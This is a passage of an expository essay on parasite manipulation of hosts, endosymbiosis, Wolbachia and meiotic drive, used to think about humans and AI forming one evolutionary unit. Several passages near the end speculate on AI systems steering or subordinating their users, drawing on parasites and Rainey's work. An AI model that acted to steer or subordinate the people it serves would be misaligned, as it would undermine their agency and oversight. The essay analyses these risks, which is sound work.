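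The ant's own nervous system probably still controls the climbing, in circumstances that the fungus has changed. An ant has to coordinate six legs to climb a plant, and nothing in the images shows how fungal cells around the muscles could do that, so the evidence doesn't establish that the fungus moves the ant through its muscles. David Hughes, the senior member of the team, pointed out in *'Zombie ant' brains left intact by fungal parasite* (2017) that the fungus may alter the brain chemically without entering it. He suggested that it might preserve the brain so that the ant survives long enough to bite.

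*Mechanisms behind the Madness*, a review of fungi that alter insect behaviour, lists a separate group of species that do invade the brains of living flies, aphids and grasshoppers. *Neural mechanisms of parasite-induced summiting behavior in ‘zombie’ Drosophila* studied fruit flies that one such fungus drives to climb before they die. It found fungal cells packed into one region of the brain and absent from the central complex, but it remains unclear whether this pattern causes the climbing.

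The lancet fluke seems to steer its host through a much smaller contact. Infected ants climb grass blades and clamp on with their jaws. *3D virtual histology at the host/parasite interface* describes scans of five infected ants. One ant had two larvae in a nerve centre below the brain, but only one touched nervous tissue, in the area that holds the motor neurons for closing the jaw. A single larva in the right place may be enough to steer the ant. Nobody can yet infect ants with this fluke in the laboratory, so nobody has tested the idea experimentally.

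### Two parasites with opposite goals

Comparing an infected animal with a healthy one shows that the infection changed something, but sickness alone can also change behavior. Hafer and Milinski (2015), in *When parasites disagree*, came closer to testing directly who governs by infecting one host with two parasites that had opposing as-if goals.

The tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus* starts in a copepod, a tiny freshwater crustacean, moves to a stickleback when the fish eats the copepod, and finishes in a bird that eats the fish. A larva needs about eleven days in the copepod before it can infect a fish, and it dies if a fish eats the copepod sooner. A young larva therefore benefits if its copepod keeps still and escapes notice, while an older one benefits if its copepod moves about and gets eaten.

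Hafer and Milinski used laboratory-bred copepods, so that no earlier infection could affect the results, and kept each one in its own small well of water on a plate. They exposed some copepods to a larva on day 0, some on day 7, and some on both days, and left others uninfected. Every other day from day 9, a device dropped the plate by three millimetres to imitate a fish that had struck and missed, and a camera filmed the next 15 minutes. For one minute just after the drop and another at the end of the filming, the researchers recorded whether each copepod had moved in each two-second interval. They did this without knowing which treatment the copepod had received. They started with 1,992 copepods across two experiments but analysed only 147 in the first and 111 in the second, because they kept only those in which every intended larva had established itself.

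Copepods with a single young larva moved less than uninfected ones, while those with a single older larva moved about as much as uninfected ones. These two groups differed clearly from day 13 to day 17, so a copepod carrying one larva of each age was then under conflicting influences. If each larva had acted as it does alone, such a copepod should have shown intermediate activity. Instead it was more active than copepods with only young larvae, and Hafer and Milinski could never distinguish its activity from that of copepods with only an older larva.

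The second experiment tested whether the older larva prevailed because it was larger. It paired one older larva with two young larvae of about the same combined volume, and the older one still prevailed. The groups were small, with 18 copepods carrying both ages in the first experiment, so a slight influence from the younger larva could have gone undetected, though a half-and-half compromise would have been hard to miss.

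When each larva was alone in a host, the young one had the larger effect, since the older one did not raise activity above normal in these experiments. Yet in copepods carrying both, the older larva in effect cancelled the younger one's influence, and the animal behaved like a healthy one. An observer would have thought the copepod was controlling its own behavior.

Hafer and Milinski suggest a possible mechanism, though the actual one remains unknown. Every larva has to stop suppressing its host's activity when the larva matures. If it does this by releasing a substance into the copepod, that substance could also stop a younger larva's suppression, and the older larva would not need to detect its rival. On this account, the older larva's ability to override the younger one evolved as a way to end its own suppression of the host.

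The stakes were also unequal. "The infective parasite has less to lose than the not yet infective parasite", Hafer said in Max Planck Society's *Mutual sabotage in parasites* (2016), because an older larva that waits may still reach a fish later. Suppose the young larva would lose all its expected offspring if eaten a week early (*h* = 1), and the older one would lose a fifth of its own if delayed a week (*a* = 0.2). Under the weighted sum from earlier, the young larva should then prevail whenever its weight is above 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17. It lost, so under these assumptions its weight was at most that.

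This estimate may exaggerate what the young larva could gain by resisting. Hafer and Milinski note that if copepods with an older larva seldom survive another week in nature, a young larva that fought back would usually die anyway, so selection would not favour resistance. They compare the young larva to ants that slave-making species steal as pupae. Worker ants usually prevail over their own queen in conflicts over the ratio of daughters to sons, but stolen workers raise the ratio that suits the slave-maker queen, because they have no offspring or sisters in that nest who would benefit if they did otherwise.

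### When the parasites belong to different species

One larva's outright win over another of the same species could depend on both using the same chemistry. Hafer and Milinski (2016), in *Inter- and intraspecific conflicts between parasites over host manipulation*, repeated the experiment with a second parasite, the roundworm *Camallanus lacustris*, which also has to pass from copepods to fish. They analysed 240 copepods in one experiment and 150 in another, and timed how long each copepod took to move again after the drop.

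An older nematode prevailed completely over both a younger nematode and a young tapeworm. Just after the drop, copepods with an older tapeworm and a young nematode were more active than those with a young nematode alone and less active than those with an older tapeworm alone. By the end of the recording, they were no more active than copepods with a young nematode alone, so on that measure the younger parasite prevailed.

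The nematode is the stronger manipulator. Hafer and Milinski think that both species may lower the host's activity in a similar way, which would let either one's method of doing so work against the other. A parasite that is ready to move to its next host therefore has an advantage, but it is not guaranteed to prevail over a stronger rival of another species.

Hafer (2016), in *Conflicts over host manipulation between different parasites and pathogens*, collects further cases, some of which do end in compromise. Small freshwater crustaceans called gammarids can carry one worm that needs to reach a fish and another that needs to reach a bird. Gammarids with both worms swim at a depth between those of singly infected animals, but they react to light like gammarids with only the fish worm. Hafer advises caution because the researchers collected these hosts already infected, so they could not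 be sure the worms had caused the difference.

Hafer, publishing as Hafer‐Hahmann, later pooled 1,635 measurements from 207 studies of parasitic worms that spread when a predator eats the host. She expressed each effect as the difference between infected and uninfected hosts in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning that infected hosts were easier to catch. Mature parasites averaged 0.72. If the measurements follow a bell curve, the average host of a mature parasite is easier to catch than about 76 per cent of uninfected hosts. Immature parasites averaged 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Mixtures of the two averaged 0.74, about the same as mature parasites alone. This agrees with the copepod results, although the mixtures come from only 11 studies. Hafer‐Hahmann concedes that the result is less surprising because immature parasites have so little effect on average.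 The copepod experiments are stronger evidence because their young larvae had a large effect when alone.

### Manipulation or illness

Much of this research faces the objection that the host is simply ill. An infected animal may move oddly because a worm has drained its energy or damaged its tissue, and a predator may then catch it more easily even if no parasite gene evolved to cause this. The host may also be defending itself against the infection. *Adaptive host responses to infection can resemble parasitic manipulation* argues that only experiments can separate cause from consequence.

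Whether the change in the host is a by-product matters for who governs. If it is, the parasite influences its host as graph paper influenced Licklider's research, with no as-if goal behind the effect.

Hafer‐Hahmann found strong signs that small studies are published mainly when they show the expected effect. Mature parasites had smaller effects when experimenters infected the hosts (0.47) than when the hosts were infected in the wild (0.85), although it was unclear whether accounting for this difference improved her statistical model. One possible reason for the difference is that bolder or weaker animals catch more parasites in the first place.

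Illness does not easily explain why the effects of the tapeworm and the nematode on copepods reverse when the larva matures. A stress response would have to stop at just that point. Two young larvae should also cause more stress than one, but in Hafer and Milinski's experiments two did not lower activity any further than one. The later rise in activity is easier to explain as illness, because a hungry copepod might take more risks, but Hafer and Milinski cite evidence that this tapeworm does not seem to deplete a copepod's resources.

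Some changes also fit the parasite's needs closely. Thomas, Poulin and Brodeur (2010), in *Host manipulation by parasites*, describe a worm that has to get from gammarids into water birds. Infected gammarids are easier for birds to catch, but they swim up to 35 per cent faster when attacked by a crustacean predator, in which the worm could not complete its life cycle.

Removing the parasite is another test. Perrot-Minnot, Cézilly and Musset, in *Laser-based selective killing of a manipulative parasite reveals partial reversibility*, used a laser to kill worm larvae inside live gammarids, and the changes in the hosts partly reversed. This suggests that the living parasite was maintaining the changes that reversed, while the rest could be lasting damage or a lasting adjustment by the host. Thomas and colleagues add that a change in the host could begin as an incidental effect of infection,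 and that selection could then refine it if it happened to help transmission.

### The dispute over *Toxoplasma*

*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that can infect any warm-blooded animal but reproduces sexually only in cats. *The role of parasite-produced dopamine in Toxoplasma gondii-altered host behaviour* cites estimates that about a quarter of people worldwide have antibodies to it. *T. gondii* forms cysts in the brain and is the most famous parasite suspected of manipulating mammals.

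The case for manipulation comes mainly from rodents. *Toxoplasma-induced behavior changes* reports the best-known result, which is that infected rodents lose their aversion to the smell of cats but not to the smell of other predators. *Beyond Latency*, a 2025 review of thirty years of research, adds that infected rats are more active and less wary of new things, which makes them easier to trap. A rat that approaches cats would carry the parasite to the host it needs.

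Later work with mice has weakened the claim that the effect is specific to cats. *Comprehensive analysis of Toxoplasma gondii migration routes and tissue dissemination* describes infected mice that also lose their aversion to the smells of foxes and rats. The effect grew with the number of cysts in the brain, and high numbers were associated with long-lasting immune activity there. Weakened strains that formed few cysts had mild effects. This looks more like general damage from inflammation than a mechanism specific to cats. It does not settle whether the parasite steers its host, because a mouse that has lost all caution will still sometimes meet a cat.

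The mouse results also conflict, with some studies finding more anxiety or movement after infection and others finding less. Mice fall ill from this parasite more readily than rats do, so a sick mouse is easy to mistake for a manipulated one. *Diseases Caused by and Behaviors Associated with Toxoplasma gondii Infection* calls the theory of a fatal attraction to cats controversial, though its summary leaves little doubt that the parasite affects rodent behaviour in some way.

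The human evidence is weaker. In one study of university students, infected men rated the smell of cat urine as more pleasant than uninfected men did. Other research links infection to psychosis, depression and anxiety. *From cats to cortex*, a mini-review from May 2026, finds a biological route plausible because the parasite carries two genes that resemble the gene for a key enzyme in dopamine production. But its causal evidence comes from animal experiments, and its human data are correlational. Cats rarely prey on people, so any effect on us would probably be a by-product of what the parasite does in rodents.

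### Why a simple organism can direct a complex one

A parasite can get by with very little control because the host supplies the rest. The fungus needs an ant to climb and bite in a suitable place, and the ant already has the legs, jaws, neurons and muscles to do so. The wasp needs to keep the cockroach from running.

Thomas and colleagues rightly object to describing hosts as normal animals with one altered trait. Some infected gammarids swim towards light, rise in the water, flee the wrong way and store more energy. But the changes they can tie to transmission all help get the gammarid eaten by a bird. Control of this kind can affect many traits and still be narrow in what it achieves.

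The parasite also does not have to work out which neurons or muscles to act on, because natural selection has shaped its behaviour over many generations. Suppose a mutation raises a parasite's chance of reaching its next host from 10 to 11 per cent and changes nothing else. The ratio of mutants to ordinary parasites then grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. If the ratio starts at one to a million, the mutants become as numerous as the ordinary parasites after about 145 generations, since 1.1<sup>145</sup> is about a million. Many small improvements could accumulate in this way without any individual parasite learning anything.

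Hosts evolve too, and a host that resisted would often leave more offspring, but selection for resistance can be weak when infection is rare. Hafer and Milinski report that fewer than 1 per cent of sticklebacks in the lake their tapeworms came from are currently infected, and the tapeworm is rare in copepods as well. Most copepods will never meet the parasite, but every tapeworm has to pass through a copepod. Biologists call a related imbalance the life-dinner principle.

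Parasites show why the second premise is wrong to treat capability as a single quantity. An ant is far more capable than a fungus at nearly everything, but that doesn't help it in its last hours, when the fungus steers it. To steer a host, a parasite needs access to the right part of it and a method of acting on that part that works. An AI system with write access to a brain would have the access, but not the thousands of generations of selection. A company could do some of the same searching much faster by trying many versions on many users and keeping the most effective. Some writers already compare smartphones and chatbot personas to parasites.

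The person could also be the simple component, with the AI as the host. This version might encourage supporters of merging, since a weak component can evidently hold a strong one to an outcome such as staying still. But people would want an AI to do far more than that, and a fungus would need a much richer connection to make its ant do a thousand different things on request. A host that learns quickly might also find a way around a fixed method of control, which an individual ant cannot do.

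### How far the steering goes

Most infections do not work like this. *The role of parasite-produced dopamine* describes parasites that seem to manipulate vertebrate brains as a "notable minority", and says that some of them alter only a few behaviours. The examples people remember are also the most dramatic, and Hafer‐Hahmann suspects that manipulation is weaker on average in host-parasite pairs nobody has studied.

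The arrangement is also often short. The ant dies within hours of biting, the cockroach lives only as long as the larva needs it, and the copepod's role ends when a fish eats it. A parasite that has finished with its host has no reason to keep it working, so these cases are weak evidence about who would govern a partnership meant to last for decades.

Some parasites leave their hosts alive. *Parasite-induced hormonal manipulation associated with severe male reproductive costs* draws on nearly two decades of records of wild gelada monkeys, some of which carry a larval tapeworm. Males with signs of recent infection had 65 per cent more of the hormone oestradiol in their blood and a much higher risk of losing access to females, equivalent to about 1.5 fewer offspring. These records are weaker evidence than an experiment would be that the tapeworm caused these effects.

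How a parasite gets to its next host also affects which host behaviour it favours. Hafer describes gammarids that carry two parasites, a worm that has to reach a bird and a microscopic parasite that passes from a mother to her young, as the bacterium *Wolbachia* does. When the worm is the only parasite, it drives gammarids up towards the surface, where birds feed. Gammarids with both stay at about the same depth as those with only the microscopic parasite, which would die if a bird ate its host. These animals also came from the wild, so an experiment would have to confirm that the microscopic parasite keeps them from rising.

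## Mitochondria and other microbes that moved inside cells

Unlike a worm on its way to a bird's gut, a microbe that mothers pass to their young needs its hosts to survive and breed. Some bacteria have lived this way inside other cells for so long that neither can live without the other. The most familiar example is mitochondria, the structures in nearly every human cell that release most of the usable energy in our food. They descend from bacteria that moved into another microbe more than a billion years ago, and the host came to depend on them for energy. Mitochondria supply this vital ability but do not govern our cells, so supplying one is not enough to set the direction of the whole.

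### How a bacterium became part of a cell

In *endosymbiosis*, one organism lives inside the cells of another. In 1967, Lynn Margulis revived the idea that mitochondria began this way, and *Physiology, anaerobes, and the origin of mitosing cells 50 years on* (Martin, 2017) returned to the theory. The host was an archaeon, a single-celled organism that looks like a bacterium but is only distantly related to bacteria. The union produced the eukaryotic cell, which has a nucleus and is the type of cell that makes up all animals, plants and fungi.

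How the bacterium got in is uncertain. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* discusses a farming hypothesis, in which the host kept captured bacteria as a reserve for when food was scarce, and another in which the bacterium was a parasite that became trapped among the host's membranes. It also mentions that cells researchers had infected with bacteria could not live without them several years later, so dependence can develop quickly even when the bacteria are harmful at first.

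Once inside, the bacterium lost many genes because the host already supplied what they provided. Others moved to the host's chromosomes, but almost no genes moved in the opposite direction. A cell usually has many mitochondria and one nucleus. When a mitochondrion breaks up, the cell survives, and pieces of the mitochondrion's DNA sometimes end up in a chromosome. If a gene works there, losing the mitochondrial copy does no harm, and a mitochondrion with less DNA to copy may multiply faster. When a nucleus breaks up, the cell dies, so genes had little chance to move from the nucleus to the mitochondria.

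A gene in the nucleus is useful to a mitochondrion only if the gene's protein gets inside it. The cell makes the protein outside the mitochondrion, usually with a short stretch at one end that works as an address label. Channels in the mitochondrion's membranes recognise the label and draw the protein in. The textbook chapter *Endosymbiosis* (2022) uses this import to distinguish an organelle, a working part of the cell, from a bacterium that lives there, because an organelle relies on the host's proteins for more than its food.

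A free-living bacterium of the same broad group typically has a few thousand genes. Human mitochondrial DNA has 37, of which 13 carry instructions for proteins and 24 for RNA molecules that help build them. Human mitochondria contain more than 1,100 different proteins, so about 99 per cent come from genes in the nucleus. The most gene-rich mitochondrial genomes known, in some single-celled organisms, have fewer than 70 protein genes. The malaria parasite's has three, and some organisms that live without oxygen have relics of mitochondria with no DNA at all. The number of genes that moved to the nucleus is harder to determine. Estimates run to several hundred, but only a minority of today's mitochondrial proteins clearly trace back to the bacterium, and the host or other microbes supplied the rest.

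The 13 proteins that human mitochondria still make are all parts of the machinery that releases energy. Genes in the nucleus encode the enzymes that copy and read mitochondrial DNA, as well as the proteins a cell uses to digest damaged mitochondria. The nucleus therefore has most of the power to correct problems. Mitochondria have a little, because a protein that leaks out of them can cause the cell to kill itself, though the nucleus encodes that protein too.

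So the partner that kept the genetic information took control, rather than the one that supplied the energy. This was not a victory of the archaeon over the bacterium, because the bacterial genes that moved to the nucleus now pass to the next generation with the host's own genes, through both sons and daughters, and are selected in the same way. A gene's as-if goals depend on how it reaches the next generation, whatever its ancestry, and the few genes still inside the mitochondria get there by a different route.

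### Male sterility in plants

In most species only mothers pass on mitochondria. This makes no difference to nearly everything a body does, since nuclear and mitochondrial genes both do better in a plant that grows well and resists disease. But selection on the two kinds of genes favors different levels of investment in male offspring or pollen, because a mitochondrion in a pollen grain usually has no descendants.

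Most flowering plants are hermaphrodites, which make both seeds and pollen, so the conflict takes place within one plant. Suppose each plant makes 100 seeds and its pollen fathers another 100 on its neighbours. Its mitochondrial genes are only in the first 100. Each copy of a nuclear gene has an even chance of getting into each of the 200, so it is also in about 100. If a mitochondrial mutation stops the plant making pollen, and the plant puts the saved resources into 20 extra seeds, its mitochondrial genes are in 120 seeds and each nuclear copy is in about 60. The mutation spreads among mitochondria if it increases the number of seeds at all, whereas a nuclear gene would break even only if the number of seeds doubled.

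*Selfish genetic elements* counts the English botanist Dan Lewis's account of this conflict among the first clear statements that genes in one body can be at odds. *Mother's Curse effects on lifespan and aging* describes mitochondrial mutations that turn hermaphroditic plants into females by blocking pollen. Plants with these mutations are fairly common, and their condition is called *cytoplasmic male sterility*.

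As sterile plants spread, pollen becomes scarce and each plant that still makes it fathers more seeds. If half of the 100 plants in the example are sterile, the population produces 11,000 seeds, and each of the 50 pollen-makers fathers 220. A copy of a nuclear gene in a pollen-maker then gets into 160 seeds, against 60 in a sterile plant. A nuclear gene that restores pollen to a sterile plant therefore gains more as the sterility spreads, and *Evolution and maintenance of mtDNA gene content across eukaryotes* reports that such restorer genes exist. Many known restorer genes make a protein that enters the mitochondrion and disables the RNA of the gene causing the sterility, so the nucleus restores pollen through the same import system that it uses to supply the mitochondrion.

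When every plant in a population carries both the sterility gene and its restorer, all of them make pollen and look ordinary. The conflict shows only when someone crosses them with plants from a population that never evolved the restorer, and some of the offspring are male-sterile. Plant breeders use this to produce hybrid seed. By crossing repeatedly, they can put one variety's nuclear genes into another variety's cells, which amounts to a swap test, and get male-sterile plants.

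Similar mutations in animals would harm males and spare females, an effect called the mother's curse, but the evidence is weaker than in plants. *Mother's Curse effects on lifespan and aging* lists support from fruit flies, seed beetles, hares, mice, humans and other animals, but studies of many of the same groups have also given contradictory results. *No evidence for strong cytonuclear conflict over sex allocation* looked for conflict between mitochondrial and nuclear genes in a hermaphrodite flatworm, where theory predicts it, and found no strong sign. One proposed reason is that most animals' mitochondrial genomes are too small to leave much room for such mutations.

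Mitochondria can also compete with one another inside a single cell. *The Red Queen in mitochondria* describes yeast mutants whose shortened mitochondrial DNA copies itself faster than normal. Yeast cells that inherit it cannot respire and grow more slowly, yet in laboratory experiments the mutants spread through populations that began with healthy cells and mated with outsiders. When only one parent passes on mitochondria, those in a cell are nearly identical, which limits this competition. *Selfish genetic elements* reports that this is a widely held explanation for why single-parent inheritance evolved, although some biologists dispute it.

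### Wolbachia

*Wolbachia* is a genus of bacteria that live in the cells of insects and other small animals and pass from mother to young in the egg. According to *Metabolic Contributions of an Alphaproteobacterial Endosymbiont in the Apicomplexan Cardiosporidium cionae*, it infects between 25 and 70 per cent of insects, and its bacterial order is probably the closest living relative of mitochondria. Unlike mitochondria, *Wolbachia* has kept its own bacterial genome and can use it to change its host's reproduction.

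In some insects, *Wolbachia* kills male embryos. Males don't pass the bacterium on, so a bacterium in a son loses nothing when he dies, and its copies in his sisters benefit if his death leaves the sisters with more food or less competition. In other insects, it turns genetic males into females, which can pass it on. *Inheritance through the cytoplasm* attributes these effects and the mother's curse to maternal inheritance, which ties an element's success to its female hosts and not to its male ones. Selection on the bacterium therefore favours more infected daughters, whatever the effect on sons.

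The commonest effect is subtler. When an infected male mates with an uninfected female, many of the embryos die, while infected females can mate with any male without this loss. Let *p* be the share of the population that is infected, *s* the share of embryos that die in the incompatible matings, and *F* the number of offspring that an infected female has relative to an uninfected one whose embryos all survive. If infected mothers always pass the infection on, it spreads when

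*F* > 1 − *p*·*s*.

When almost no hosts are infected, *p* is close to zero and *F* has to be above 1. This is why Hoffmann and Cooper (2024) write in *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum* that these bacteria must improve the host's fitness to get started. Once the infection is common, the condition is much easier to meet. If half the embryos die (*s* = 0.5) and the infection costs its host 5 per cent of her offspring (*F* = 0.95), it spreads wherever more than a tenth of the population already has it. When 90 per cent are infected, an uninfected female would lose 45 per cent of her offspring, so she would be better off with the bacterium, but only because so many others have it.

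Sullivan (2017), in *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis*, calls relationships of this kind addictive because the microbe enters a basic process of the host and creates a new need. Hoffmann and Cooper are more cautious about calling this manipulation, since biologists have often assumed the cost to the host without measuring it. They also cite theory that predicts the embryo deaths will gradually decline, and they note that newly acquired microbes tend to be parasitic and to become more helpful when mothers pass them on.

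### Whether such unions are partnerships

Keeling and McCutcheon (2017) argue in *Endosymbiosis* that a host and its microbe can depend on each other to survive without both benefiting. They apply this to cases usually taken as model partnerships, including the bacteria that feed sap-sucking insects and the organelles of our own cells. They argue that such unions are better understood as struggles for power, in which the host often exploits the microbe.

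Dependence is poor evidence of benefit, because it can result from losing the ability to leave. Whether a party has benefited depends on what it is compared with. Mitochondria are far more numerous than they would be if their ancestor had died out, but the ancestor's free-living relatives survived, and they still have thousands of genes and can move from place to place. Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues (2019), in *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*, argue that exploitation is the simpler explanation for the origin of many unions. A host can benefit from a captive immediately, whereas cooperation from the start usually requires elaborate safeguards against cheating. Benefits to the captive may evolve later.

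A theoretical preprint has since argued nearly the reverse. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, model a host and a microbe that cannot live apart. Selection acts on hosts, which compete with other hosts, and separately on the microbes inside each host, which compete with one another. Their simplest case ignores the microbe's effect on its host and assumes strictly maternal transmission and no bias in mutation. The expected share of sites in the microbe's genome that carry a variant costly to the microbe is then

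*e*<sup>−2*Kβ*</sup> / (1 + *e*<sup>−2*Kβ*</sup>),

where *K* is the number of microbes in each host cell and *β* is the disadvantage of the variant inside the cell. With a disadvantage of 1 per cent, costly variants occupy about 45 per cent of sites when a cell contains 10 microbes, about 12 per cent when it contains 100, and almost none when it contains 1,000. Helping the host is costly in this sense, so large populations of microbes tend to lose the traits that help.

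In the fuller model, selection among hosts opposes exploitation by the microbe, but the microbe still usually evolves to exploit its host, especially if microbes can move between hosts. Often the host evolves in response and ends up no better off. If microbes pass only from parent to offspring, their interests can align with the host's, but only if the host population is large enough. Lynch and colleagues conclude that a host can enslave a microbe only under narrow conditions.

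The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Keeling and McCutcheon reason from unions that have lasted, which are the most likely to have met the narrow conditions. Mitochondria pass from parent to offspring, rarely move between hosts, and have lost most of the genes they might use to exploit a host. *Wolbachia*, which has kept many more genes, still kills the male offspring of some hosts.

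### Rainey and Hochberg's claim

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg take the eukaryotic cell as a precedent for people and AI. In a 2025 opinion article, they argue that the two could become one *evolutionary individual*, a unit that natural selection favours or eliminates as a whole. They place the idea within the theory of major evolutionary transitions in the article's opening, which Bownds (2025) reprinted in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* In these transitions, units that were once autonomous become components of a larger one, as when genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into bodies, and solitary insects into colonies.

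The AI they describe is spread through a society's institutions rather than implanted in one person's head. It does not reproduce, but it persists, learns from people and shapes them in return, and probably modifies its own code in response to what happens. Competition, or economic or ecological pressure, would favour the systems that integrate best with human networks, even if nobody planned it.

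*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) lists three early signs: AI systems already influence people's choice of partners, careers and education; people train AI, which then affects their behaviour; and people increasingly rely on AI for memory and decisions. These are signs of influence and dependence, but a society can depend just as heavily on its electricity grid without forming an individual with it.

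Rainey and Hochberg sketch a future in which humans would supply reproduction and energy while AI served as the hub for information. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) says more plainly that humans could become subcomponents of an entity that AI coordinates. The comparison with the cell does not fit this sketch exactly, because the partner that took control of the cell also kept most of the instructions for building the next generation, whereas Rainey and Hochberg give reproduction to the humans and coordination to the AI. If control follows heredity, their arrangement would favour the humans, and if it follows information processing, it would favour the AI. The mitochondrial case doesn't show which is right, because the nucleus handles both heredity and information processing.

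Hochberg regards such a transition as "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since the parts also lost their autonomy in earlier transitions, which produced more complex and stable forms. That may reassure readers concerned with the stability of the whole more than those concerned with its parts, because the bacterium lost most of its genes even though the eukaryotic cell has been very stable. Both biologists expect the outcome to depend largely on how societies govern AI, and they want people to study past transitions to keep human agency in this one.

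### Rainey's three routes

In a later paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) points out that the bacterial ancestor of mitochondria came from outside, whereas people made AI. He calls a transition *autogenic* when a lineage produces a new component itself and later takes it into its own system of reproduction. Most things that lineages produce, such as tools, language and duplicated genes, never form a new individual. A few become independent lineages, like the cancers that pass between animals. Rainey describes three routes by which AI might become part of an individual.

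In the first case, AI systems persist and improve through retraining but have no offspring. Today's large language models broadly fit this description. They can change which people do well, and so affect human evolution, but no human–AI unit has descendants. Rainey allows a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system, but places it largely outside full evolutionary individuality because the combination does not reproduce.

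In the second route, AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve as separate lineages, then form partnerships with people as the bacterium did with the archaeon. These lineages could evolve interests that conflict with ours, and Rainey expects the partnership to need policing, sanctions or a choice of partners to hold together. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt objects that it remains unclear how humans and replicating AI lineages would come under this kind of selection, and considers replicating organisations instead.

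In the third route, which Rainey considers the clearest candidate, children inherit AI from their parents. A reliable rule would be enough, without putting AI into human DNA. For example, a law could give every child a copy of the AI system its parents have shaped through use. The human-AI pair would then have offspring that resembled it, and selection could act on the pair.

In each case, the composite must vary, reproduce and pass on its traits. Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) describes how a transition could be recognised but does not predict one.

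Rainey warns that if it did happen, having made AI would not give humans control of the result. Selection would act on the whole, regardless of where its parts came from. The part best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and information would take over regulation, and humans could end up like mitochondria, in "an essential but subordinate role".

### What would count as reproduction

Three years earlier, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) described the rule of inheritance and supported it with an experiment on bacteria. The experiment tested whether an outside rule can make two organisms evolve as a unit before they have any tie of their own. Two of Rainey's colleagues filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which differed only in the fluorescent protein they made. A balanced mixture glowed yellow.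 Every 48 hours they discarded half of the wells and started two new wells from each remaining one, using about 100 cells for each new well. When they chose the wells at random, green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds, because they grew faster. When they kept the yellowest wells, both kinds survived.

The experiment shows that selection on groups can overcome an advantage that one member has within them. It does not show that the bacteria evolved any dependence on each other, which Rainey expects from continued selection and supports with a mathematical model. The experimenters chose which colour to favour, which matters more here than it did to Rainey's argument. They wanted yellow, but their rule would have favoured red if they had wanted that. A law that made parents hand their AI systems to their children would put lawmakers, and any company that could alter what the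 devices copied, in the experimenters' place. Rainey also worries that states and religious or political groups might use the transfer to bias behaviour towards their own goals.

Present arrangements fall well short of his condition. Parents do pass on phones, subscriptions and settings, which he counts as a beginning. But a child who starts using a chatbot usually gets the company's current model, the same one the neighbours' children get, and the parents' own chatbot use has had almost no effect on it. Only the human half of the pair has inherited its traits. *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* makes the same distinction with bodies and cities. Cells reproduce within a body and the body itself also reproduces, whereas a city does not reproduce when its people have children.

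Athreya (2025) judges whether a union is becoming one individual by how much the partners depend on each other to survive and how closely they synchronise their reproduction. People and AI score low on the second because a human generation lasts about 25 years, while companies replace their models within months. Even under Rainey's rule, selection among families would be slow. If there were one pair of a particular kind for every hundred others, and that kind left 10 per cent more descendants per generation, it would need about 48 generations, or some 1,200 years, to equal the others in number.

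Businesses could go through this process faster than families. In the 2026 paper, Rainey imagines a firm whose routines, training methods and decisions are stored in an AI system that can be copied to a new site, where it recruits new staff. The new firm would resemble the old one, so market competition could favour the firms that copy themselves most reliably. Such a firm meets the condition better than a family does, but its people are in a worse position than mitochondria, which pass into the daughter cells when a cell divides. The copied firm takes its AI with it but not its employees, whom it keeps or replaces according to how well they comply.

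Rainey's claim that humans and AI could form a new evolutionary individual depends on reproduction, by his own definition, but his warning about subordination does not. The jewel wasp governs a cockroach for several days without forming an individual with it, and an AI system could likewise govern its users within a single lifetime. An evolutionary individual also would not need to have a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a human–AI composite could have some properties of an evolutionary individual and still need further organisation to become cognitively integrated.

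Reproducing together would mainly change whether the partners can separate. *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* distinguishes parts that share an interest only while they stay together from parts that can no longer withdraw. Mitochondria can no longer withdraw, so nuclear genes that badly damaged them would be lost along with them. A person who uses an AI system today can switch to another, and the company can drop the person, so the system's success does not depend on what happens to any one user.

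## Selfish genes and cancer: rogue parts and how bodies suppress them

Nearly all the genes in an animal's nucleus reach the next generation by the same route, through its sperm or eggs, so a gene that helps the animal breed usually helps the others too. Mitochondrial genes take a different route, which is why some of them make plants male-sterile. Some nuclear genes still spread at the expense of the animal that carries them, as do some of its cells, yet most bodies work well. The way a body restrains these genes and cells might suggest how a person could restrain an AI.

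### A chromosome with more than its share

An animal has two copies of most chromosomes, one from each parent, and each copy normally ends up in half of its sperm or eggs. *Meiotic drivers* are stretches of DNA that get into more than half. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the best-studied drivers, the *t haplotype* of house mice, a block of linked genes on chromosome 17. A male with one *t* copy and one ordinary copy passes the *t* copy to between 90 and 100 per cent of his offspring.

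He makes equal numbers of both kinds of sperm, but the *t* genes impair the tails of the ordinary ones. Early in sperm development, these genes make products that probably reach all the sperm and disrupt a protein that controls swimming. The *t* sperm also make an altered version of that protein, which stays inside them and partly restores their swimming.

*Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports that, in laboratory crosses, 89.7 per cent of 175 pups with a carrier father and an ordinary mother inherited the *t* copy. Of 203 pups with a carrier mother and an ordinary father, 51.8 per cent inherited it, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

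Suppose an ordinary mouse leaves 100 offspring, so that each copy of its chromosome 17 gets into about 50. A driver that 90 per cent of offspring inherit, and that costs its carrier 30 per cent of its fertility, gets into 63 of the carrier's 70 offspring. It spreads although every carrier has fewer young. If *m* is the share of offspring that inherit the driver and *c* is the fraction of offspring that the carrier loses, a rare driver spreads when

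*m*(1 − *c*) > 1/2, which rearranges to *c* < 1 − 1/(2*m*).

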